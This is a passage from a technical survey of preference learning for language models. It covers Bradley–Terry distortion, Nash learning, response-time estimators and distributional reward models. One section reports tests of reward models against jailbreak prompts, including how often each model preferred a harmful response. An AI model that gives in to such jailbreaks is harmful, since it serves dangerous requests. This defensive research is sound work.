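| Nash learning | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |

The exact form of the first bound is $\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$, which is 2.34 when $\beta=4.6$.

No method can avoid this distortion, because responses can tie in every comparison even when one has a higher average utility. Suppose 38% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 62% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.3. The 38% choose the special response 99% of the time and the 62% choose it 20% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons against each of the others, which also tie among themselves. No amount of such data can reveal which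 response is special, and with many responses a guess will almost always miss it. The special response has an average utility of 0.38 and the others 0.19, so the distortion (their ratio) is 2.0. Shrinking the minority and weakening the majority's preference raises this ratio to 2.34.

Reward-based training can do much worse when a KL limit keeps the language model near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, and the numbers here follow their construction with $\beta=4.6$. In this example, 96% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. The other 4% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. A beats B in 70% of direct comparisons, but the data contain very few of these because nearly every comparison involves C. B beats C 4.9% of the time, mostly because the 4% prefer B, while A beats C 4.6% of the time, so the fitted reward is 0.08 higher for B than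 for A. If the starting model almost never writes C and the KL limit prevents it from learning to, training can only move it toward A or B, and the reward favors B. B's average utility is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for A. With a similar population at $\beta=10$, average utility is lower by a factor of more than 600.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this trap by doing without scores. It looks for a language model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against any other model within the KL limit. The guarantee takes two lines. Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines, which gives, for average utilities $U$,

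$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big(L\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\big),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

The Nash model wins at least half the time against the best model, meaning the one with the highest average utility. If $x$ is a response from the Nash model and $y$ is one from the best model, the left side is at least 0 on average, so the best model's average utility is at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash model's. The ratio $L/\ell$ is the exact expression above.

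To provide this guarantee, Nash learning needs a model that predicts the winner of any pair and a training process that compares responses with each other. It doesn't produce a score that a developer could use to filter data. It also doesn't recover average utility. In the grant example, it would choose B, which wins most of the comparisons.

### What the worst cases leave open

These bounds describe the worst possible population and don't measure how often real populations come close to it. They also cover only one prompt at a time. The exponential bound relies on comparisons that nearly always include a response the language model almost never writes, whereas developers usually compare outputs from the model they are training or from similar ones. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training can be when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. In the example,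 B's lead is only 0.08, so the KL penalty would have to be very weak for training to eliminate A completely.

A ratio also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons can't determine. If even the worst response had positive value for everyone, the same losses would produce a smaller ratio.

Survey data provide some evidence of how often disagreement matters. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treated the answer options as responses, and estimated each option's reward for each group of people. They then calculated Borda counts while varying how often each option appeared as an opponent in comparisons. This changed the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

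In one survey question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count with equal sampling ranked the third answer first, although Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning all ranked it second or third. Average reward was highest for "not at all likely". The researchers inferred the rewards from each group's answers, assuming a choice model and one reward per political group, so these averages aren't independent measurements of utility. Survey answers also differ from chatbot responses because nobody has to pick one answer for the whole country.

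Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss more directly with people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and calculated utility from held-out ratings. In the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single choice for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. Their own method, which can serve different responses to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. It works best when the members of a group share a favourite, but it needs to know each person's group in both training and use. A chatbot has far more possible answers than four, but the result suggests that ordinary differences in taste can be far milder than the worst case.

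### Knowing who gave each label

Annotator identifiers provide some of the missing information. Even two labels from the same person help. If one person's answers to the same question agree more often than answers from two different people, the excess shows how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to estimate the variance of the reward gap between people, and then correct the Bradley–Terry prediction:

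$$P(A\succ B)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean gap and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. When half the people have a gap of 4 and half have 0, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. The uncorrected formula predicts that A wins 88% of the time and the corrected one 72%, much closer to the true 74%. In the grant example, where the variance is 19.4, the corrected "probability" is −0.16. The correction suits mild disagreement and can fail completely when a few people feel very strongly.

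With more information, exact recovery is possible. Suppose there are $m$ equally common types of people, and one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the unanimous pairs. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$, the odds that everyone chose A rather than B are

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}=e^{m\bar\Delta}.$$

Among pairs whose $m$ labels all agree, the log-odds of choosing A over B, divided by $m$, exactly equal the mean gap. The grant example would have five types, four preferring B by 1 and one preferring A by 10. When all five agree, they choose A about 400 times as often as B, and $\log(400)/5$ is about 1.2, which is the mean gap. But only about one set of labels in 190 is unanimous, and the method discards the rest.

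Shirali and colleagues prove that methods such as DPO, which train the language model directly on preferences, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three annotator types, any such loss that finds the right answer given unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer therefore has to accept either some bias or the need for a very large number of labels.

Their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't show this drawback, because human annotators wouldn't keep answering until they agreed, as the simulated ones did. They simulated three types of user with different tastes in length, and resampled the labels for each pair until all three types agreed. The resulting reward model matched the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training on anonymous labels.

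They suggest instead fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels. This requires enough data for each type and a way to find the types. Each annotator's Bradley–Terry scores are also in units of that annotator's own noise, so a careful annotator has larger gaps between scores than a careless one with the same values. A plain average therefore gives careful annotators extra weight, regardless of how much they care.

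### Using response times

People tend to choose faster when one option is much better, as in the experiment with rotated bars. Recording how long each choice takes could therefore reveal strength of preference without identifying anyone. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times this way in reward modelling. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) does too, but assumes that everyone shares one reward. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and aim for the population average.

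In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, evidence for A over B accumulates as a random walk. It drifts at a speed $v$, the difference between the person's utilities for A and B. The person chooses A when the total reaches $b$ and B when it reaches $-b$. If response times are ignored, this is the Bradley–Terry model with $P(A\succ B)=\sigma(2bv)$. Response times add information because the total was probably drifting fast when the person chose quickly.

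The estimator turns each choice into a number, $z\,w_b(t)$, where $z$ is 1 for A and −1 for B, and $w_b(t)$ depends on the response time $t$. For very fast choices, $w_b(t)$ is close to $b/t-1/b$, which is distance over time minus a correction for random noise. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected value of this number is exactly $v$ for every person:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,z\,w_b(t)\mid v\,]=v.$$

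Averaging over people therefore gives the mean utility difference, even if each person makes only one choice. With many different pairs, ordinary least squares on these numbers recovers the average preference vector, because the method in effect turns comparisons into noisy reports of utility. The developer doesn't need to know $b$ in advance, because it can be inferred from the frequency of very fast answers.

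However, the method requires everyone to have the same $b$, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. If people differ, the estimate of $b$ converges to the lowest value in the population. Someone who needs twice as much evidence as another annotator takes about twice as long to express an equally strong preference, so the method would estimate that person's preference at no more than about half its actual strength. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating $b$ separately for groups that a developer can observe, such as annotators using different interfaces. That wouldn't help with differences within a group.

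Reading time is another difficulty. In the basic model, timing begins when a person starts to weigh the options, but with two long chatbot answers, people may spend most of the measured time reading. The paper corrects for a fixed delay and proposes treating length as an extra feature, but it leaves random delays for future work.

So far, the method has been tested on simulations and on choices between payments, but not on chatbot responses. In simulations that followed the drift-diffusion model, the error of the response-time estimate kept shrinking with more data, while the error of the Bradley–Terry fit levelled off. In the real data, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person and used the average as the target. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity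 to that target of about 0.998 (an angle of roughly 4 degrees), compared with about 0.993 to 0.994 (roughly 6 degrees) for the pooled Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement is consistent, but ignoring the disagreement did little harm on this data. Logging response times takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even before anyone knows how well the method works for long texts.

### Whether the average is the right target

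All of these remedies, apart from Nash learning, aim at average utility. Aouad and colleagues defend this aim by citing the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk. Shirali and colleagues argue, more practically, that comparisons determine each person's scores only up to an added constant, and that an average ranks responses the same way whatever those constants are. The ranking can change under a rule that maximises the worst-off person's score, because adding 10 to one person's scores can change who is worst off.

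Shirali and colleagues' own example shows what the average can miss. Three equally large groups judge summaries. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The average is 1.33 for long and for short, but 1 for medium. Bradley–Terry ranks the medium summary first by 0.01, which Shirali and colleagues call promoting mediocrity. But if these numbers are comparable between people, the medium summary is the only one that every group values above 0, while two of the three groups place no value on the long summary, and the same is true of the short one.

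Average utility also lets a few people with intense preferences decide for everyone. Suppose 2% of users prefer that a chatbot endorse a conspiracy theory, by 100 units of utility, while 98% prefer a factual answer by 1 unit. Average utility favours the conspiracy theory by 1.02. Bradley–Terry favours the factual answer by 0.93, because it limits each person's influence. The same limit made the admissions chatbot leave out the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who devised the admissions example, also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

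Majority-like rules have other advantages. They give each person one vote per comparison, so nobody has to decide whether one person's preference of 10 is as strong as another's. Exaggeration also affects them less. In the grant example, if the high-income students reported a preference of 3 instead of 1, the average would switch to B, but the vote would not.

Annotators can manipulate the Borda count in a different way, however. In the example where A has the highest average utility but B ranks first, all of A's supporters prefer B to C. If more than one in six of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C would fall below 80% and A would rank first. A rule based on head-to-head majorities would choose A even if everyone answered honestly, so someone who favours majority rule has a reason to prefer Nash learning to a Bradley–Terry reward.

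No loss function can distinguish the grant from the conspiracy theory, because in both cases a small group cares a great deal and everyone else cares a little. The difference is that the students need the information, while the conspiracy theory is false. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient", but the conspiracy example suggests that it isn't always necessary either. A developer has to find the prompts where people disagree, perhaps with a reward model that outputs a spread of scores, and decide which disagreements should be settled by a vote. If an admissions chatbot can ask about family income, the best solution may be to give different users different responses.

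## Learning a distribution of rewards

A single score can't show that a few students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant while the rest would rather read something else. A distributional reward model outputs a spread of possible scores for each response, and a wide spread can help the developer find responses people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed such models to detect hidden context. Later work has changed the form of the distribution and the labels used to train it.

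### A mean and a spread

The simplest version gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats its score as Gaussian. This is the general form of Thurstone's 1927 model, in which the amount of noise can differ between responses. If the two scores are independent, the gap between them has variance $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$, and the loss for a label that prefers A to B is

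$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

Suppose A's mean is 1 above B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the denominator is 0.71 and the ratio is 1.41, so A wins with probability 0.92. If both are 2, the denominator is 2.83, the ratio is 0.35 and the probability is 0.64.

| Standard deviation of each score | A wins | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
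|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.08 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.45 | 1.02 |

Under Bradley–Terry, a model can fit a pair that annotators disagree on only by shrinking the gap between the two scores. A model that learns a distribution of rewards can instead keep the gap between the means and widen the distributions. If response A has the higher mean, this raises the loss a little on labels that prefer A and lowers it a lot on labels that prefer B.

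### Other shapes

A Gaussian has one peak, but opinions about a response may have two. Four other kinds of model allow for this.

| Output for each response | Usual labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of $n$ fixed scores | Comparisons | $-\log\big(P(u_A>u_B)+\tfrac12P(u_A=u_B)\big)$ |
| Probability of each quality level from 1 to 9 | Comparisons, some quality labels | $-\log P(u_A>u_B)$ |
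| Several quantiles | Ratings | Tilted absolute error |
| Random samples from a diffusion model | Ratings or comparisons | Squared error in predicting added noise |

The first is the categorical model, also from Siththaranjan and colleagues. It learns the shape of a response's reward distribution from comparisons with a variety of other responses. Suppose half of people rate a response 5 and the other half rate it 1. It will beat a response that everyone rates 2 only half the time, whereas a response that everyone rates 3 will always beat it. But the loss depends only on which score is higher, not on the spacing between scores, so changing the top score from 5 to 100 would change the means without changing the loss.

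*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses nine ordered quality levels and adds no new layer to the language model. The distribution consists of the probabilities that the model gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token. The loss counts only the probability that the preferred response has a strictly higher level, so ties don't reduce it. If everyone would rate two responses a 5, two distributions concentrated entirely on 5 describe them perfectly, but the probability of a strictly higher level is zero and the loss is infinite. The model has to spread out at least one of the distributions, so some of the spread comes from the loss rather than from differences in people's ratings.

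The gradient of this loss also pushes chosen responses towards level 9 and rejected ones towards level 1. To give the levels a meaning, the researchers labelled responses as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to place their probability in levels 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. In a test without these quality labels, replacing this loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

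Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) predicts quantiles. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the standard loss is $\tau$ times the error when the rating is above the prediction and $1-\tau$ times the error when it is below. For ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the best prediction for the 10% quantile is 1. The model learns the quantiles separately, so it can wrongly predict a 10% quantile that is higher than the 20% quantile.

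In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) learn a distribution of rewards without assuming its shape. In training, they add a random amount of Gaussian noise to a known reward, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy reward, the noise level and the response's hidden state. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over ten steps. Each run produces one sample, and the samples from 32 runs form the distribution.

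Comparison data doesn't include reward values, so Wang and colleagues give the chosen response a target of 0.5 and the rejected one a target of −0.5, and add a Bradley–Terry loss. These targets can give the learned reward distribution two peaks even when nobody disagrees. For example, if everyone ranks a mediocre response below the good ones and above the bad ones, it may be chosen in half its comparisons, so half its targets are 0.5 and half are −0.5.

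### What comparisons cannot identify

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation in the Gaussian model changes no preference probability, because the factor cancels:

$$\frac{c\mu_A-c\mu_B}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_A^2+c^2\sigma_B^2}}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}.$$

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons cannot identify the means and spreads. Their proof uses this scaling problem and the fact that adding a constant to every mean also leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Bradley–Terry avoids the scaling problem by fixing the size of the noise.

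The proof uses one factor for the whole data set, but the factor can differ between prompts because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A model could give the egg responses a spread of 0.5 and two poems a spread of 2, or the reverse, and fit the labels equally well. Comparisons therefore cannot identify the most divisive *prompts*, unless the way the network pools similar prompts happens to put them on a common scale.

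Having few responses per prompt makes this worse. Two responses give one preference probability, but two unknowns remain even after fixing the zero and the scale. Three responses give three probabilities for four unknowns, and it takes four responses to have as many probabilities as unknowns. When two responses have equal mean rewards, the preference probability is 50% whatever their spreads, so an evenly split vote carries no information about the spreads.

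The formula also assumes that the two scores are independent, although the same person judged both responses. If people who like one response tend to like the other, the scores are positively correlated, and the variance of the gap becomes $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$. With a mean gap of 1 and equal standard deviations, a 92% win rate implies that each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the scores are independent, but 1.6 if their correlation is 0.9.

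*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that comparisons of two responses cannot reveal these correlations, and argues for asking people to pick the best of three. Suppose A, its near-copy A′ and an unrelated response B each win half their comparisons. If all three scores are independent and equally spread, each response is the best of three a third of the time. If A and A′ nearly always get the same score from the same person, B is best half the time, and A and A′ share the other half.

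Ameli and colleagues describe the variance of each score difference in their chatbot rankings as identifiable, even though many sets of correlations produce the same variance. Win rates alone don't determine even that variance, only its size relative to the mean gap. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, describes a common restriction that gives a unique answer by treating the last item as independent of the others and setting the variances of the first and last items to 1. The restriction doesn't provide evidence that this answer is right.

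Graded labels can supply the missing reward scale. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a reward gap below 0.5 in either direction as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. With a mean gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each reward, the model predicts 22% ties. Doubling all three numbers halves that to 11%, so the share of ties now distinguishes the two cases. They also include a correlation between the two rewards, which they set in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

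### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra questions about each response: is it worth more than a low bar $\tau_1$, and is it worth more than a high bar $\tau_2$? Under the Gaussian model, the share of people who answer yes to question $k$ is

$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{\sigma}\right).$$

Let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The two questions then give two equations, $\mu-\tau_1=\sigma z_1$ and $\mu-\tau_2=\sigma z_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

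$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1.$$

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If 84% of people put a response above the low bar and 16% put it above the high one, then $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-1$, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Training adds the loss for these answers to the preference loss.

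The proof needs the share of people who would place a response above each bar, but no people made these judgments in the language-model experiments. An existing reward model or a DeepSeek judge scored each response once, and the researchers set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Because each response has one fixed score, it always falls on the same side of a bar, as if everyone agreed. The spread learned from such anchors mostly measures how hard the judge's score is to predict, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

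The table gives accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench and on PPE-Preference, a test built from human preferences. The anchored model used the smaller of two DeepSeek judges.

| Training data | Test | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-Preference | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
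| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-Preference | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model is no better than Bradley–Terry overall. The anchors help a good deal on RewardBench but hardly at all on human preferences. The other two models had no access to the judge, so the improvement may come from the judge's information about which answers are good rather than from a better estimate of the spread. Bradley–Terry with an extra loss for the same anchor labels would be a fairer comparison.

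### Disagreement is not lack of data

Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread of their reward distributions represents hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data. If 2,000 people split evenly over a response, more labels will only confirm the split, whereas they could settle the matter if the model has seen just two labels on an unfamiliar topic. The distribution can be wide in both cases, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats its width as a sign of both annotator disagreement and low model confidence.

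Refitting the model on resampled annotators can help distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty due to limited data. If five refits put a response's mean reward between 1.9 and 2.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 each time, people disagree and the estimate is stable. If the means range from −1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 each time, the developer needs more data. The developer first has to put all the refits on the same scale, because preference comparisons don't determine it.

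Even with unlimited data, a wide spread need not mean that people want different things, because anonymous labels don't distinguish disagreement from wavering. The model can also use the spread to absorb other errors in the likelihood. In the tax example, where people preferred A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90% and A to C 60%, Bradley–Terry missed every pair by 14 points. A Gaussian model comes much closer:

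| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.71 | 10 | −20.6 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | −0.23 |

These values predict 60%, 90% and 61%. But the pattern in that example came from limited attention, not from different tastes. Everyone who read the responses carefully would agree that A is the best answer, yet A has by far the widest spread, and a developer who ranked responses by the 1% quantile would put it last.

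### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one data set

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on HH-RLHF's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. To measure the effect of hidden context, they adapted the explained variance from regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

It is 1 if responses differ only in their means and 0 if all the variation is within responses.

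| Training labels | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two criteria lowered $r^2$ in both models, so the measure detected hidden context without any information about it. A single value of $r^2$ means little by itself, because 0.53 corresponds to a mixture in one column and a single criterion in the other. Doubling all the scores leaves $r^2$ unchanged. However, if the means come from many prompts, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change $r^2$, and comparisons do not determine that constant.

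The researchers then tried to use the spread against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They paired each prompt with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often the reward model preferred the harmful one.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
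| Single score, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself. When they ranked responses by mean reward, both distributional models chose the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from the quantile rule, which more than halved the categorical model's rate of harmful choices without reducing its helpfulness accuracy.

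The low-quantile rule didn't necessarily favour safe responses. A refusal scores badly on helpfulness, just as a harmful answer scores badly on harmlessness, so the reward distributions for both include low scores. The researchers' example compared two responses to a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had the higher mean reward but also the wider spread, so its low quantile was lower. On data where annotators disagreed more about refusals than about harmful answers, the same rule would favour compliance.

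### Why annotators disagreed

HH-RLHF has a known source of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues looked for sources of disagreement in two ordinary data sets from 2024, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the individual annotations that the public versions had merged. After they set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes of disagreement in samples of the disputed pairs. The table lists the most common causes, and a pair could have more than one.

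| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Most disagreements thus had an understandable reason. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Which is better depends on what the user had in mind, so two annotators could disagree without either making a mistake.

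Reward models that give each response a single score barely reflected these disagreements. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, including one that predicted HelpSteer2's merged ratings. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Reinforcement learning on such a model would favour one side of a divisive question almost as strongly as it would favour a clearly better answer.

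They also tested whether the models could identify strongly divisive pairs, measuring the probability that a divisive pair gets a higher disagreement score than one on which annotators agree. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
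| Mean and variance, independent scores | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded and correlated | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of the five rating levels | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

A small Bradley–Terry gap did not indicate disagreement. The distributional models detected disagreement better, but none did so well. With 500 test pairs, of which about 55 to 75 were strongly divisive, each detection figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the results don't separate the two mean-and-variance models on HelpSteer2. The independent version's low accuracy is puzzling, because the same loss matched an ordinary reward model in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment. The cause may be something in the training rather than the loss itself. The best detector on HelpSteer2 learned from ratings, which give direct evidence of the spread of scores for a single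 response.

### How closely diffusion samples match human ratings

Researchers can also check a learned distribution directly against ratings from several people. Wang and colleagues used three measures to compare samples from their diffusion model with repeated HelpSteer2 ratings, which range from 0 to 4. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two measures compare the share of ratings at each level. The baseline predicts the same overall mix of ratings for every response.

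| Rating | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same mix for every response | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same mix for every response | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model fits the helpfulness ratings better than the baseline on all three measures. It fits the correctness ratings worse on two of them, so it has learned roughly where those ratings lie but not the shape of their distribution. Even a perfect model would not reach zero, because HelpSteer2 has only three to five ratings per response. If half of people would rate a response 2 and half would rate it 4, the ratings from four people would be 0.375 away from the true distribution on average.

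The model's samples fell into separate groups for 63.2% of responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate groups are therefore a weak sign that people disagree about a particular response.

On a set of reward-model benchmarks, the diffusion model trained on ratings averaged 66.2. ArmoRM, a model with the same training data and base model but an ordinary output layer, averaged 62.3, and a quantile model averaged 64.1. Much of the diffusion model's lead came from one benchmark, RMB, where it scored 78.0. Without RMB, the quantile model would lead 64.7 to 63.9. Skywork-Reward-V2, the strongest single-score model in the comparison, averaged 76.9 with far more training data, which suggests that data matters more for benchmark accuracy than the form of the output.

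### From a distribution to a decision

The mean is the obvious way to turn a distribution into a single reward, but the Gaussian model's mean does not recover average utility. Whenever the model fits a pair exactly, the response chosen more often has the higher mean. In the Pell Grant example, that is the response that omits the grant, which Bradley–Terry also scores higher. A categorical model could represent a small group with a strong preference, but its means depend on how far apart the developer spaced the scores.

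A low quantile penalises spread; for a Gaussian, the 1% quantile is $\mu-2.33\sigma$. Doubling all the means and standard deviations doesn't change how this rule ranks the responses to a prompt, so the rule avoids one of the identification problems. Wang and colleagues used a milder penalty, $\mu-0.4\sigma$, to choose the best of several responses. It helped slightly in every setting. With 32 candidates, the average score on tasks with checkable answers rose from 57.64 to 57.80. Fang and colleagues also found that selecting by lower quantiles gave better responses, as scored by another reward model.

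Penalizing answers for a wide spread in predicted reward is less likely to help when an answer is simply right or wrong. The spread is a useful warning when half the annotators miss an error, but the penalty also lowers the score of a correct proof that half of them can't follow.

A developer can also leave uncertain pairs out of training or send them to a person. When Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of pairs with the least certain winner, accuracy on RMB's helpfulness comparisons rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. The improvement may not come from the distribution, because a developer using a single-score model can also skip pairs with a small gap between scores. The distribution has a clearer advantage when the gap is large but people are divided.

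Zhang and colleagues used their rating-level model in this way to search WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' prompts. Of the 50 prompts it flagged as most divisive, 21 produced disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance in all 21. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general capability tests. In training, a developer could instead write an explicit policy for them rather than let a quantile determine the choice.

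### Whose views a low quantile protects

Ranking responses by a low quantile of their reward protects the people who like a response least only if their share of users is larger than the quantile. Suppose everyone values a conspiracy theory at 0, while 98% of users value the factual answer at 1 and the other 2% value it at −100. The factual answer ranks higher at the 5% quantile, where its value is 1, but lower at the 1% quantile, where its value is −100. The small group determines the ranking at any quantile below 2% and has no effect at any quantile above 2%, whether its members are conspiracy theorists or people with a rare allergy.

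The result also depends on where each person's scale starts. Suppose the high-income students, 80% of the total, value the Pell Grant response at 0 and the alternative at 1. If the low-income students value the two at 0 and −10, the 10% quantiles are 0 and −10, and the grant response wins. If the low-income students instead value them at 10.5 and 0.5, the quantiles are 0 and 0.5, and the alternative wins, which protects the high-income students from a mild annoyance. Every student's preference is equally strong in both cases, so comparisons between the two responses could not show which case is real.

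*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding et al., 2024) describes a further problem when a system makes several choices in a row. A separate distribution for each response doesn't record which people gave it low values. Suppose half of users value answers A and B at 1 and C at 0, and the other half value A and B at 0 and C at 1. All three answers have the same distribution. A conversation containing A and B gives the first group a total of 2 and the second group 0, while a conversation containing B and C gives each group 1. A model that stores only the three distributions can't tell the fair conversation from the unfair one.

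Their method instead learns a set of complete reward functions or policies, without needing to know who belongs to which group. It starts with many random candidates and puts the comparisons in random order. For each comparison in turn, it discards the candidates that disagree with it, unless all the remaining candidates do. Different orders select different candidates, and repeated rounds of selection and small random changes improve the set. A developer can then look for the candidate that a proposed response satisfies least, which keeps each group's views together.

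Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if the labels contain no errors, every group's best policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy satisfies all the same comparisons and more. But a Pareto-optimal candidate may reflect a combination of preferences that no one holds, so a developer who always protects the worst-served candidate could be protecting a group that doesn't exist.

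## Checking whether the likelihood fits

Training does not show when the likelihood is wrong, so a developer has to check for a mismatch separately. It makes sense to start with checks that need only held-out labels, then move on to those that need repeated labels, annotator identifiers or another training run.

### Compare likelihood as well as accuracy

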